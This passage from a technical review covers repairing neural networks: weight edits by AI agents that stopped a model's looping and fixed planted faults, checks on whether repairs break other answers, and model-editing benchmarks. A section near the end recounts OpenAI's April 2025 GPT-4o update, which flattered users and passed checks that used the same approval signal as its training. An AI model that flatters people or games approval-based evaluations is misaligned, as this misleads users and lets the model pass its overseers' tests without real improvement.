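The method in the last row finds the direction and the amounts without a language model, but it uses the two layers that Astra chose, and Barry knew from Astra's edit what form a solution could take. The comparison shows that a conventional method can make this repair, but not that anyone would have found it as quickly without Astra's example.

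Gradient training also works. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only the weights with the largest gradients, at most 139,750 of them, on the model's own correct answers. This took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor. With the 32,768-token limit, the trained models scored about 46 percent and Astra's edit scored 52 percent. With a 4,096-token limit, training gave 39.5 percent and Astra's edit only 6.7 percent, so the model Astra repaired still needed many tokens to finish. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of the trained edit gave 62.2 percent at the longer limit, which suggests the two edits fix partly different problems.

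Wang and colleagues classify Astra's edit as activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction while it runs. They also found that Astra's short, artificial texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's real outputs. Writing those texts may have been the most useful part of Astra's work. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a smart human researcher could have done all of this. That is probably true, but most teams with a faulty model don't have such a researcher available.

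### What happened when others repeated the search

One successful search is weak evidence of how often the method works. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 searches with Astra as the editor. The searches targeted Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B and covered seven benchmarks. Each search had 50 forward requests and up to 300 runs of Python code.

The best mathematics search changed just 1,023 of the small model's weights and raised its score on MATH-500 from 8.35 to 37.80 percent. Astra built a direction from the difference between words of doubt, such as "Wait" and "Maybe", and words of progress, such as "Therefore" and "Next", and subtracted it from one column of one matrix. An earlier attempt on another column had reduced correct answers from 6 to 1 out of 48.

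Astra tested the hypothesis with several controls on the same 48 problems.

| Change to the column | Correct answers, of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Subtract the doubt direction | 20 |
| Delete the column | 4 |
| Add half the doubt direction | 0 |
| Subtract a random direction of the same size | 10 |

On 1,152 other practice problems, the edit raised the number of correct answers from 126 to 484. It corrected 377 wrong answers and made 19 right ones wrong.

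Two more searches on the same task gained 5.00 and 27.30 points. Both edited the same matrix as the first search but changed between one and two million numbers, so larger edits did not produce better repairs. The searches were not exact repeats, because the prompt for the weakest search focused on loops until that search had used 46 of its 50 requests. Even so, a team that runs only one search could easily get a much worse repair than the method can produce.

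In six of the 16 searches, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm an improvement. This was sensible because an accuracy measured on 64 answers has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of many candidates will often look good by luck. On a set of medical questions, one candidate raised the number of right answers from 21 to 32 out of 64, but only from 48 to 56 out of 128 on new questions. Another candidate lowered the number of right answers from 1,376 to 1,356 out of 3,072.

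The larger model gained little. When Astra edited it for a particular task, the largest held-out gain on the target task was 3.03 points, for scientific problems. The model scored 97.70 percent on MATH-500 before editing, and the edit that had looked best in practice lowered this to 97.35 percent.

### Removing an obstruction

These results fit Takehi and colleagues' conclusion that a small edit can remove something that blocks an ability but can't add an ability that the model lacks. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, the mathematics score rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent.

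The searches by Hu and colleagues support the same explanation. The best mathematics edit also raised the small model's score on SciBench, a set of scientific problems, by 20.10 points, while the search that targeted SciBench gained only 17.11. Stopping loops could produce this result, because loops spoil answers on any subject, but teaching the model mathematics would be unlikely to. On 64 harder problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the model got none right before or after the edit.

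Even the modest gains in the larger model may come from the same cause. After its edit for following instructions, the number of practice answers that hit the length limit fell from 58 to 2 out of 1,920, and the number of correct answers rose by 32.

Before trying a weight edit, a developer should look for signs that the model can already do the task, such as success in another mode or correct reasoning that never reaches an answer. If there are none, training on new examples is a better choice.

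### Faults with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly what a perfect repair of Qwen would look like. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault, because they then know what caused it and how to fix it.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, planted faults that can occur when someone moves a vision model to a new system, such as images arriving with inverted colours or a converter flipping the small grids of weights that detect patterns. Given 50 forward calls and some sample images, the agent, Claude Opus 5.5, had to decide whether anything was wrong, name the cause and edit the weights. Li and colleagues scored each edit by the share of lost performance it restored, and counted the model as repaired at 0.8 or above. The improvement rate for training programs is calculated the same way, but with the developer's fix instead of the fault-free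 model.

Over 183 runs, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 sound ones. In the first 42 runs it was told that a fault existed, and in the other 141 it was not. The lack of edits to sound models is encouraging, but with only 21 sound models tested, the agent could still damage up to about 13 percent of such models, assuming the runs were independent.

Diagnosis was the hard part. The agent made a successful repair in 115 of the 124 runs where it correctly identified the cause and its location, and in none of the 13 where its diagnosis was wrong. Many of the faults are easy to reverse, since flipping a flipped grid restores it exactly.

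#### How the agent found the faults

Some networks store the average and spread that their activations had during training. The agent compared these with values measured on the new images, and the fault was likely in the first layer where they differed. All 12 faults that the agent missed were in models without a reliable record of these values. When Li and colleagues supplied one for a vision transformer, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulty models and missed none, compared with 4 repaired and 4 missed without it.

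In an object detector, someone had apparently raised the score for "background", but there was no reliable record to compare it with. Two of the three agents found the fault by adding up the class biases, because ordinary gradient descent doesn't change their sum. With the usual loss for a classifier, the gradient for the bias of class k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability and y_k is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The p_k and the y_k each add up to 1, so the gradients add up to 0. The sum of the biases should therefore have stayed near zero, but it was 6.03. The agents subtracted 6.03 from the background bias, to which Li and colleagues had added 6.

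The agent did much worse when one fault hid another. In 12 runs, it never found the one flipped layer in a model that also had a shuffled layer. It also struggled to put 256 shuffled channels back in order, even when it knew which layer was affected.

#### Comparison with a script

After the main experiments, Li and colleagues wrote the best repair script they could, using what they had learned from the agent's solutions. The script tests a list of known faults and keeps a change only if it improves the score on both halves of the labelled images.

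| Faults | Repaired by the agent | Repaired by the script |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds the script was written for | 33 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Five unfamiliar kinds | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

For known faults, the script is nearly as good as the agent, runs in seconds to minutes, and gives the same result every time. The agent's advantage, shown in the second row, is that it can find faults nobody told it to look for. One such fault reversed the sign of a layer's weights, and the agent recognised it because the next layer's average input was the negative of the stored value.

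The second comparison favours the agent, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose faults that weren't on the script's list and could have extended the script to cover them. The planted faults are also cleaner than many real ones. But the agent repaired eight of nine faulty copies of a model that had never been public, so it was not simply remembering famous models.

Repairing some planted faults hardly requires an agent. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) includes a repair of a matrix in which noise had overwritten a few rows. In the vision models, Li and colleagues found that a script that zeroes unusually large rows recovered 94 to 100 percent of the score lost to this kind of damage. They did not test the script on the language model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

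### Choosing from a menu of edits

In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space Without Gradient Training?*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) damaged small language models by adding the same unwanted direction to 64 columns of weights in each of two layers. A language model acting as editor chose the layers to repair, the number of columns, the strength of the edit and a method of estimating the direction. A program then did the calculation and removed that direction from the columns.

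This can restore behaviour without restoring the weights. If the original column was (1, 2) and the damage added (3, 0), removing everything in the first direction deletes the original 1 along with the damage, leaving (0, 2).

The table gives accuracy at completing sentences with the right adjective, averaged over three versions of the fault.

| Method | SmolLM2 | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
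| Undamaged model | 75.0% | 70.3% | 76.6% |
| Damaged model | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One fixed projection | 74.5% | 66.1% | 54.2% |
| Script that tries up to five edits | 74.5% | 66.1% | 75.5% |
| General-purpose optimiser, five tries | 74.5% | 0.0% | 76.6% |
| Language-model editor | 74.5% | 65.6% | 76.6% |

The fixed projection did as well as the editor on two of the three models. The editor's lead on Qwen2.5 came from a single session. After the first edit in that session, Qwen2.5 got only 6 of 64 test items right. The editor then estimated the direction another way, and Qwen2.5 got 49 right with the new edit. The script that tried several edits did almost as well as the editor, so most of the benefit seems to come from testing more than one candidate.

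The fixed methods did worse when the damage was wider. When the fault covered 256 columns of SmolLM2, the fixed projection reached 15.6 percent and the optimiser 0 percent. The editor reached 73.4 percent, but so did the script. This was one version of the fault on one model, and the repair operation suited the damage because both involved a single direction.

### Planted faults and natural ones

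A planted fault always has a repair, often a simple one, but a natural failure may not. Bolla and colleagues also made models fail through bad training, such as training on wrong labels. Their scripted edits changed average accuracy by no more than 0.6 points for each kind of bad training, while brief low-rank training raised it to between 72 and 77 percent. Bad training may change many weights in ways that no single direction captures.

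They also tried scripted projections on unmodified models. Qwen2.5 improved slightly, from 45 correct answers out of 96 to an average of 46.3, but Pythia fell from 10 to between 5 and 8. No language model chose these edits, so the experiment does not show how well one would have done.

The clearest natural successes are therefore still the repair of Qwen's loops and Takehi and colleagues' repair of a simulated car. The car had to back up before jumping a ramp and had failed in all 256 attempts. After Astra changed 3.5 percent of the controller's weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Both systems had one specific faulty behavior that blocked a result they could otherwise reach.

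For faults that appear when a model moves to a new system, Li and colleagues recommend first comparing the moved model with the original, if a copy is available. They recommend a script when the kind of fault is known, and an agent when the cause is unknown and there is a reliable record of the model's normal activations. Engineers can learn from a successful agent run which check to add to the script, so that the next model with the same fault doesn't need an agent.

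## Checking that a repair holds and breaks nothing else

After a repair, a developer has to check whether the failure is gone and whether anything else has changed. For conventional software, the developer writes a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, then reruns the older tests, which should all still pass. Programmers call a test suite with no failures "green".

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

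A patch can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. Suppose the tests for the fare function use ages 3, 30, 65 and 70, and a repair tool changes `age <= 65` to `age <= 60`. All four tests pass, but passengers aged 61 to 64 now pay 6 instead of 10. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and overfitting if it passes them but is wrong.

According to *ComPass* (2026), Qi and colleagues re-ran patches from early repair tools in 2015 and found that most of the plausible ones were wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the reasons. Some tests checked only for weak signs of a correct output, and the tests for PHP used the patched interpreter to help check its own results. Also in 2015, Smith and colleagues built repairs with one set of tests and evaluated them with another. They found overfitting in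 patches by both novice programmers and tools.

Coding agents have the same problem, though perhaps to a lesser degree. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an analysis of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, in which overfitting patches inflated the agents' success rates by 6.2 percentage points on average. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites another analysis, which concluded that overfitting may be less of a problem than researchers had assumed. The 6.2-point figure is hard to compare with the 2015 result because the latter was a share of the plausible patches, not of all the tasks.

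*Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) points out that a test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right. Even a failed test is good evidence only if the software that runs the tests works properly. Nafis looked at patches that were identical to the developer's fix and so should have passed. In one archive of Java bugs, 33.5 percent of such patches from GPT-4 had a recorded failure. Comparing a patch with the developer's fix cannot replace testing either, since 45 of 177 correct patches in a study that Wu and colleagues cite differed from the developer's version.

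### Why a learned model rarely stays green

A change to a model's weights can affect every input, so even a good repair will usually break a few answers that used to be right. If a repair breaks 1 percent of the previously correct answers, a suite that tests 500 of them has a 0.7 percent chance of passing every test.

Retraining breaks some answers even when the developer changes nothing. Suppose two training runs on the same data produce models that each get 50 of 1,000 images wrong, with 30 errors in common. Replacing the first model with the second fixes 20 answers and breaks 20 others, although the two models are equally accurate. A team can still require correct answers on a short list of critical inputs, but for all other inputs it needs to set a limit on how many answers a repair may break.

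The checks are easiest to do in this order:

1. Run the repaired model on fresh examples of the same failure. The repair rate is the share that it now gets right.
2. Run it on inputs that it used to get right. The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that were right before the repair and are wrong after it.
3. Measure robustness (whether small changes to an input still leave the answer right) and fairness (whether the model works equally well for different groups).

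A repair that fails the first check has only memorised its examples, so the later checks hardly matter. REASSURE, for instance, repaired the digits it received but almost none of the other corrupted digits. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve its behaviour in a separate audit.

The first check needs examples that played no part in the repair. Developers should also use separate data for choosing between candidate repairs and for the final measurement. Suppose a developer tries 20 useless repairs on a set of 500 images, and each one changes 50 answers, fixing or breaking them at random. The best of the 20 will seem to add about 13 correct answers, or 2.6 percentage points, but the gain will disappear on new images.

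### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

You and colleagues applied these checks to the 16 repair methods they could reproduce. They used five sets of images: handwritten digits, faces, two sets of small photographs, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The networks had between 8 and 249 layers. Methods that needed extra examples took them from a repair set. The researchers used a validation set to choose which version of the repaired model to keep and a separate test set to calculate the final scores. They ran each combination three times.

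The table shows the averages. The change in accuracy is relative, so a rise from 50 to 51 percent would count as 2 percent.

| What the method changes | Repair rate | Negative flip rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model (6 methods) | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Individual neurons (8 methods) | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |
| Particular layers (2 methods) | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |

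Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model fixed the most errors but also made the most correct answers wrong. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, made almost no correct answers wrong, but it fixed no errors on four of the five datasets.

Even these averages somewhat overstate how well the methods perform, because they leave out the combinations of method and dataset that produced no usable result. There were 17 of these among the 80 combinations (16 methods on five datasets). In 12, the method crashed or did not suit the network. In the other five, all with whole-model methods, the repair reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent.

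Of the 63 combinations that remained, only 11 fixed more than 5 percent of the errors without losing accuracy. Whole-model methods succeeded in 10 of 25 combinations, while methods that edit layers or neurons succeeded in one of 38. These results suggest that a small edit to the weights is not as safe as a changed line of code, at least with the methods You and colleagues tested.

Results also got worse as the networks got deeper. Apricot fixed over 70 percent of the errors in the 8-layer digit classifier but only 2.62 percent in a 69-layer network for small photographs, and it was one of the methods that ruined the 249-layer network. Arachne's repair rate fell from 12.70 percent on digits to 0.34 percent on ImageNet. The deeper networks also had harder images to classify, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline comes from depth alone. For larger models, You and colleagues recommend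 fine-tuning methods such as FSGMix and DeepRepair, though none of the five networks tested was a language model.

### A repair that broke as much as it fixed

The two main measures have different denominators, so they are easy to misread. In the paper by You and colleagues, the formula for the repair rate divides by all test inputs, but the reported values are clearly shares of the errors. The digit classifier got only 2.1 percent of its test images wrong, so a repair rate above 70 percent would be impossible as a share of all images.

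If a is the accuracy before the repair, r the repair rate and n the negative flip rate, then

change in accuracy = r(1 − a) − n.

For Arachne on handwritten digits, this gives 0.127 × 2.1 − 0.41 = −0.14 percentage points, which agrees with the reported fall from 97.90 to 97.75 percent. Arachne fixed about one error in eight but still made the model slightly worse, because a model that is nearly always right has far more correct answers to break than errors to fix.

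Editable Training gives a more dramatic example. You and colleagues applied it to a classifier that was right on 65.54 percent of 10,000 small photographs, and so wrong on 3,446. It fixed 36.49 percent of the errors, or about 1,257 images. The negative flip rate was 12.45 percent of all images, or about 1,245. (The text of the paper gives 12.39 percent, which would be six fewer.)

| | Right after repair | Wrong after repair | Total |
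|---|---|---|---|
| Right before repair | 5,309 | 1,245 | 6,554 |
| Wrong before repair | 1,257 | 2,189 | 3,446 |
| Total | 6,566 | 3,434 | 10,000 |

The repair fixed and broke almost the same number of images, so accuracy stayed at about 65.5 percent, even though the rates of 36 percent fixed and 12 percent broken suggest an improvement. The repair also took 323 hours, nearly two weeks.

#### Testing whether the gain is real

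Both models answered the same questions, so the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test ignores the answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. If a repair has no net effect, each remaining answer is equally likely to be a fix or a break. With b fixes and c breaks,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 12 / √2,502 = 0.24.

A useless repair would produce a difference at least this large about 81 percent of the time, so there is no evidence of an improvement. With this many changed answers, fixes would have to outnumber breaks by about 98 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

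The paired test is especially useful for small, careful repairs. Suppose another repair fixes 40 images and breaks 10. Accuracy rises by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error of about ±1.3 points for comparing two separate samples of 10,000. But the paired test gives z = 30/√50 = 4.2, so the gain is almost certainly real.

McNemar's test can't show whether a repair is acceptable, because it measures only the balance between fixes and breaks. Editable Training changed a quarter of the classifier's answers from right to wrong or the reverse, and it broke 19 percent of the answers that had been right. In an example from You and colleagues, doctors have learned when they can rely on a diagnostic model. If an update moves the errors to new kinds of case, the doctors may trust the model where it has become wrong, even if its accuracy is the same. A team should therefore report the fixes and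 the breaks separately, as well as the net gain.

### Effects on robustness and fairness

A repair method can do well on one check and poorly on another. You and colleagues measured robustness by attacking each repaired model with tiny alterations to the images and recording how often a right answer became wrong. HUDD, which retrains on images similar to representative failures, was among the best methods for accuracy but made the models easier to attack. You and colleagues suggest that it overfits to the small number of failures it uses. Editable Training made attacks less successful wherever it ran without ruining the model.

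Their fairness measure compares two groups by the model's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

unfairness = ½(|TPR₁ − TPR₂| + |FPR₁ − FPR₂|).

Suppose a model detects 90 percent of real cases in one group and 80 percent in another, with false alarm rates of 10 and 14 percent. Its unfairness is the average of the two gaps, 0.10 and 0.04, which is 0.07. On the face images, with race as the protected attribute, 3M-DNN raised unfairness from about 0.020 to 0.029. INNER, which adjusts neurons so that failing inputs produce more normal features, lowered it to about 0.013. Most methods had smaller effects.

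No method was in the top group on every measure. A developer has to decide which side effects matter most before choosing a method, and then check for them, because an accuracy score would not show any of them.

### Edited facts and realistic questions

Earlier studies reported that methods for editing facts in language models, such as ROME and MEMIT, succeeded around 96 percent of the time. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six of these methods on questions that the language model Llama 2 had answered wrongly. After each edit, the model had to answer the question as it would for a user. The average success rate was 38.5 percent.

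Most of the drop came from earlier tests being more lenient, though the questions were also a little harder than the usual ones. One question was whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the right answer is "Horacio Coppola". Earlier tests used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words at every step. Even if the model got the first name wrong, the test replaced it with "Horacio", and the model only had to predict the next word. The tests also gave credit for each matching word and cut the answer off at the length of the right one.

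Yang and colleagues tested a newer model, Llama 3, on 3,000 questions, removing these advantages one at a time. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. Fine-tuning here means training the model on one fact at a time.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier practice | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Add instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
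| Make the model write its own answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Have a judge model assess the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Let the answer run until the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The last change mattered most for all four methods. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one replied that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. In some of these failures, then, the model had learned the fact but didn't stop after stating it, though a user would still see a bad answer.

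Repeated edits did far more damage. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, the average success rate was about 10 percent, and ROME's was 0.1 percent. Later edits overwrote earlier ones, and the models also stopped answering many unrelated questions correctly. MEMIT worked best when it received all the edits in a single batch, but corrections don't usually arrive together.

#### Newer replies

Some of the same researchers later got much better results with ordinary training. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) noticed that earlier comparisons had trained the model on one fact at a time, moving on once it had learned each one, so it forgot the first ones. They instead went through all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as in normal training, and changed only one well-chosen layer or part of a layer. Success rose to about 99 percent on three datasets,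 with the model writing its own answers.

In a larger test, 99.8 percent of 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights succeeded, and the model's average score on general tasks fell only from 64.8 to 62.5 percent. However, the success rate on reworded questions was 57.6 percent, and in the smaller experiments it ranged from 12 to 76 percent, so the repair often failed when a question was reworded. The method also has to train again on all the earlier facts whenever new ones arrive. This is practical for short facts, but it is closer to retraining than to the isolated edits that ROME was supposed to make possible.

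Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models' answers depend on the whole sentence. In one example, an edit changes a model's answer for the mother language of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. The edited model then completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

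With Llama 3, nine editing methods made this mistake in 52 to 89 percent of cases on three datasets. On the fourth the rate was only 4 to 8 percent, so the paper's statement that all the methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong. Unedited language models can also mishandle "not", which may explain part of the problem. But results were also poor on another of the paper's tests, which has no negation. After MEMIT edited another model, Qwen2.5, that model completed the original sentence correctly 93.4 percent of the time on one dataset but accepted the same fact as true only 37.3 percent of the time.

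### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 had passed several checks but was still a clear mistake. It combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main training reward, which had been limiting flattery.

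OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who took part in a trial seemed to like the new model. But some of the expert testers who tried it before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI went with the measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

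The user trial was weak evidence because it used much the same signal as the training. Users' ratings were the source of the new reward and also one of the trial's measures. A model trained to get approval will probably do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better. Similarly, a software patch tends to pass the tests that a repair tool used to generate it. The expert testers were useful because their judgement was not part of the training.

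OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The second, published on May 2, also examined the release process.

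OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to that process and allow problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, to block a release even when the user trial looks good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to let volunteers try a model first. These changes address the main mistake, which was a rule that gave good numbers more weight than a vague but correct warning. The missing test was a smaller part of the problem. The changes will be harder to apply than a numerical limit, since testers will sometimes have a bad feeling about a good model.

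### Keeping the old model in the vote

Running the old and repaired models together can limit the new errors a repair introduces. In soft voting, the system averages the two models' probabilities for each class and chooses the class with the highest average. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the old model gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and the repaired model gives it 0.4. The repaired model alone would choose the wrong class, but the average is 0.65, so the vote prevents a negative flip.

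The vote can also undo the repair. If the old model gave the right class a probability of 0.1 and the repaired model gives it 0.6, the average is 0.35 and the failure returns. The method works best when the old model was confident about its right answers and unsure about its wrong ones. Other versions first adjust the two models' confidence to make their probabilities more comparable.

You et al. tried five such methods on five repaired models. For a face classifier that Apricot had repaired, the methods reduced negative flips, unfairness and the success of attacks, while accuracy stayed fairly high. A team using such a method has to run two models for every input, and should measure the repair rate again for the combination. You et al. acknowledge that voting reduces these problems without removing their cause.

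### Release gates

A release gate is a set of conditions that a new version must meet before users receive it. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for a marketing assistant built on language models. Every new version answers a bank of test questions, which grew from 59 to 133 during the study, and the gate checks five measures:

- at least 80 percent of tasks succeed
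- at least 90 percent of multi-step research conversations keep their context
- 95 percent of responses arrive within 15 seconds
- at least 95 percent of safety tests pass
- at least 80 percent of the answers that need sources cite them.

The gate promotes a version that meets all five conditions. It rejects a version if any measure is far below its target, for example if fewer than 56 percent of the relevant answers cite sources. A person decides whether to promote any version between these limits.

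The gate rejected two versions in 38 evaluations over four weeks. Both had failed badly at citing sources, and the gate would have promoted them without the citation measure. This is a good reason to measure several things separately. But Maiorano chose the citation limit partly to distinguish those two versions from normal variation, so their rejection does not show how well the gate would catch a new kind of failure.

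Fixed limits can also let a large regression through. Before the study, the assistant usually completed 92 to 95 percent of its tasks, but a version that completed only 82 percent would still pass. A gate for repairs should therefore compare each version with the previous one and require a minimum repair rate and a maximum negative flip rate. It also needs enough test cases to distinguish a real change from random variation.

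### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

Regulators face a related problem with medical devices that contain learned models. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This protects patients from bad updates but also delays good repairs. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

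- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. For the cancer model, a plan could allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It could require the new version to find at least as many cancers as the old one on a sealed test set, and to get wrong no more than a stated share of the cases the old one got right. Both conditions would have to hold for each sex and age group.

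Setting the conditions before anyone sees the results makes it harder to explain away bad ones or to choose whichever test the new version passes. But a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. If the model unexpectedly misses tumours in patients with metal implants, and the plan doesn't cover the repair, the manufacturer may need a new authorisation to release it. Until the repair is released, hospitals would have to contain the failure, for example by having a radiologist read those patients' scans without the model.
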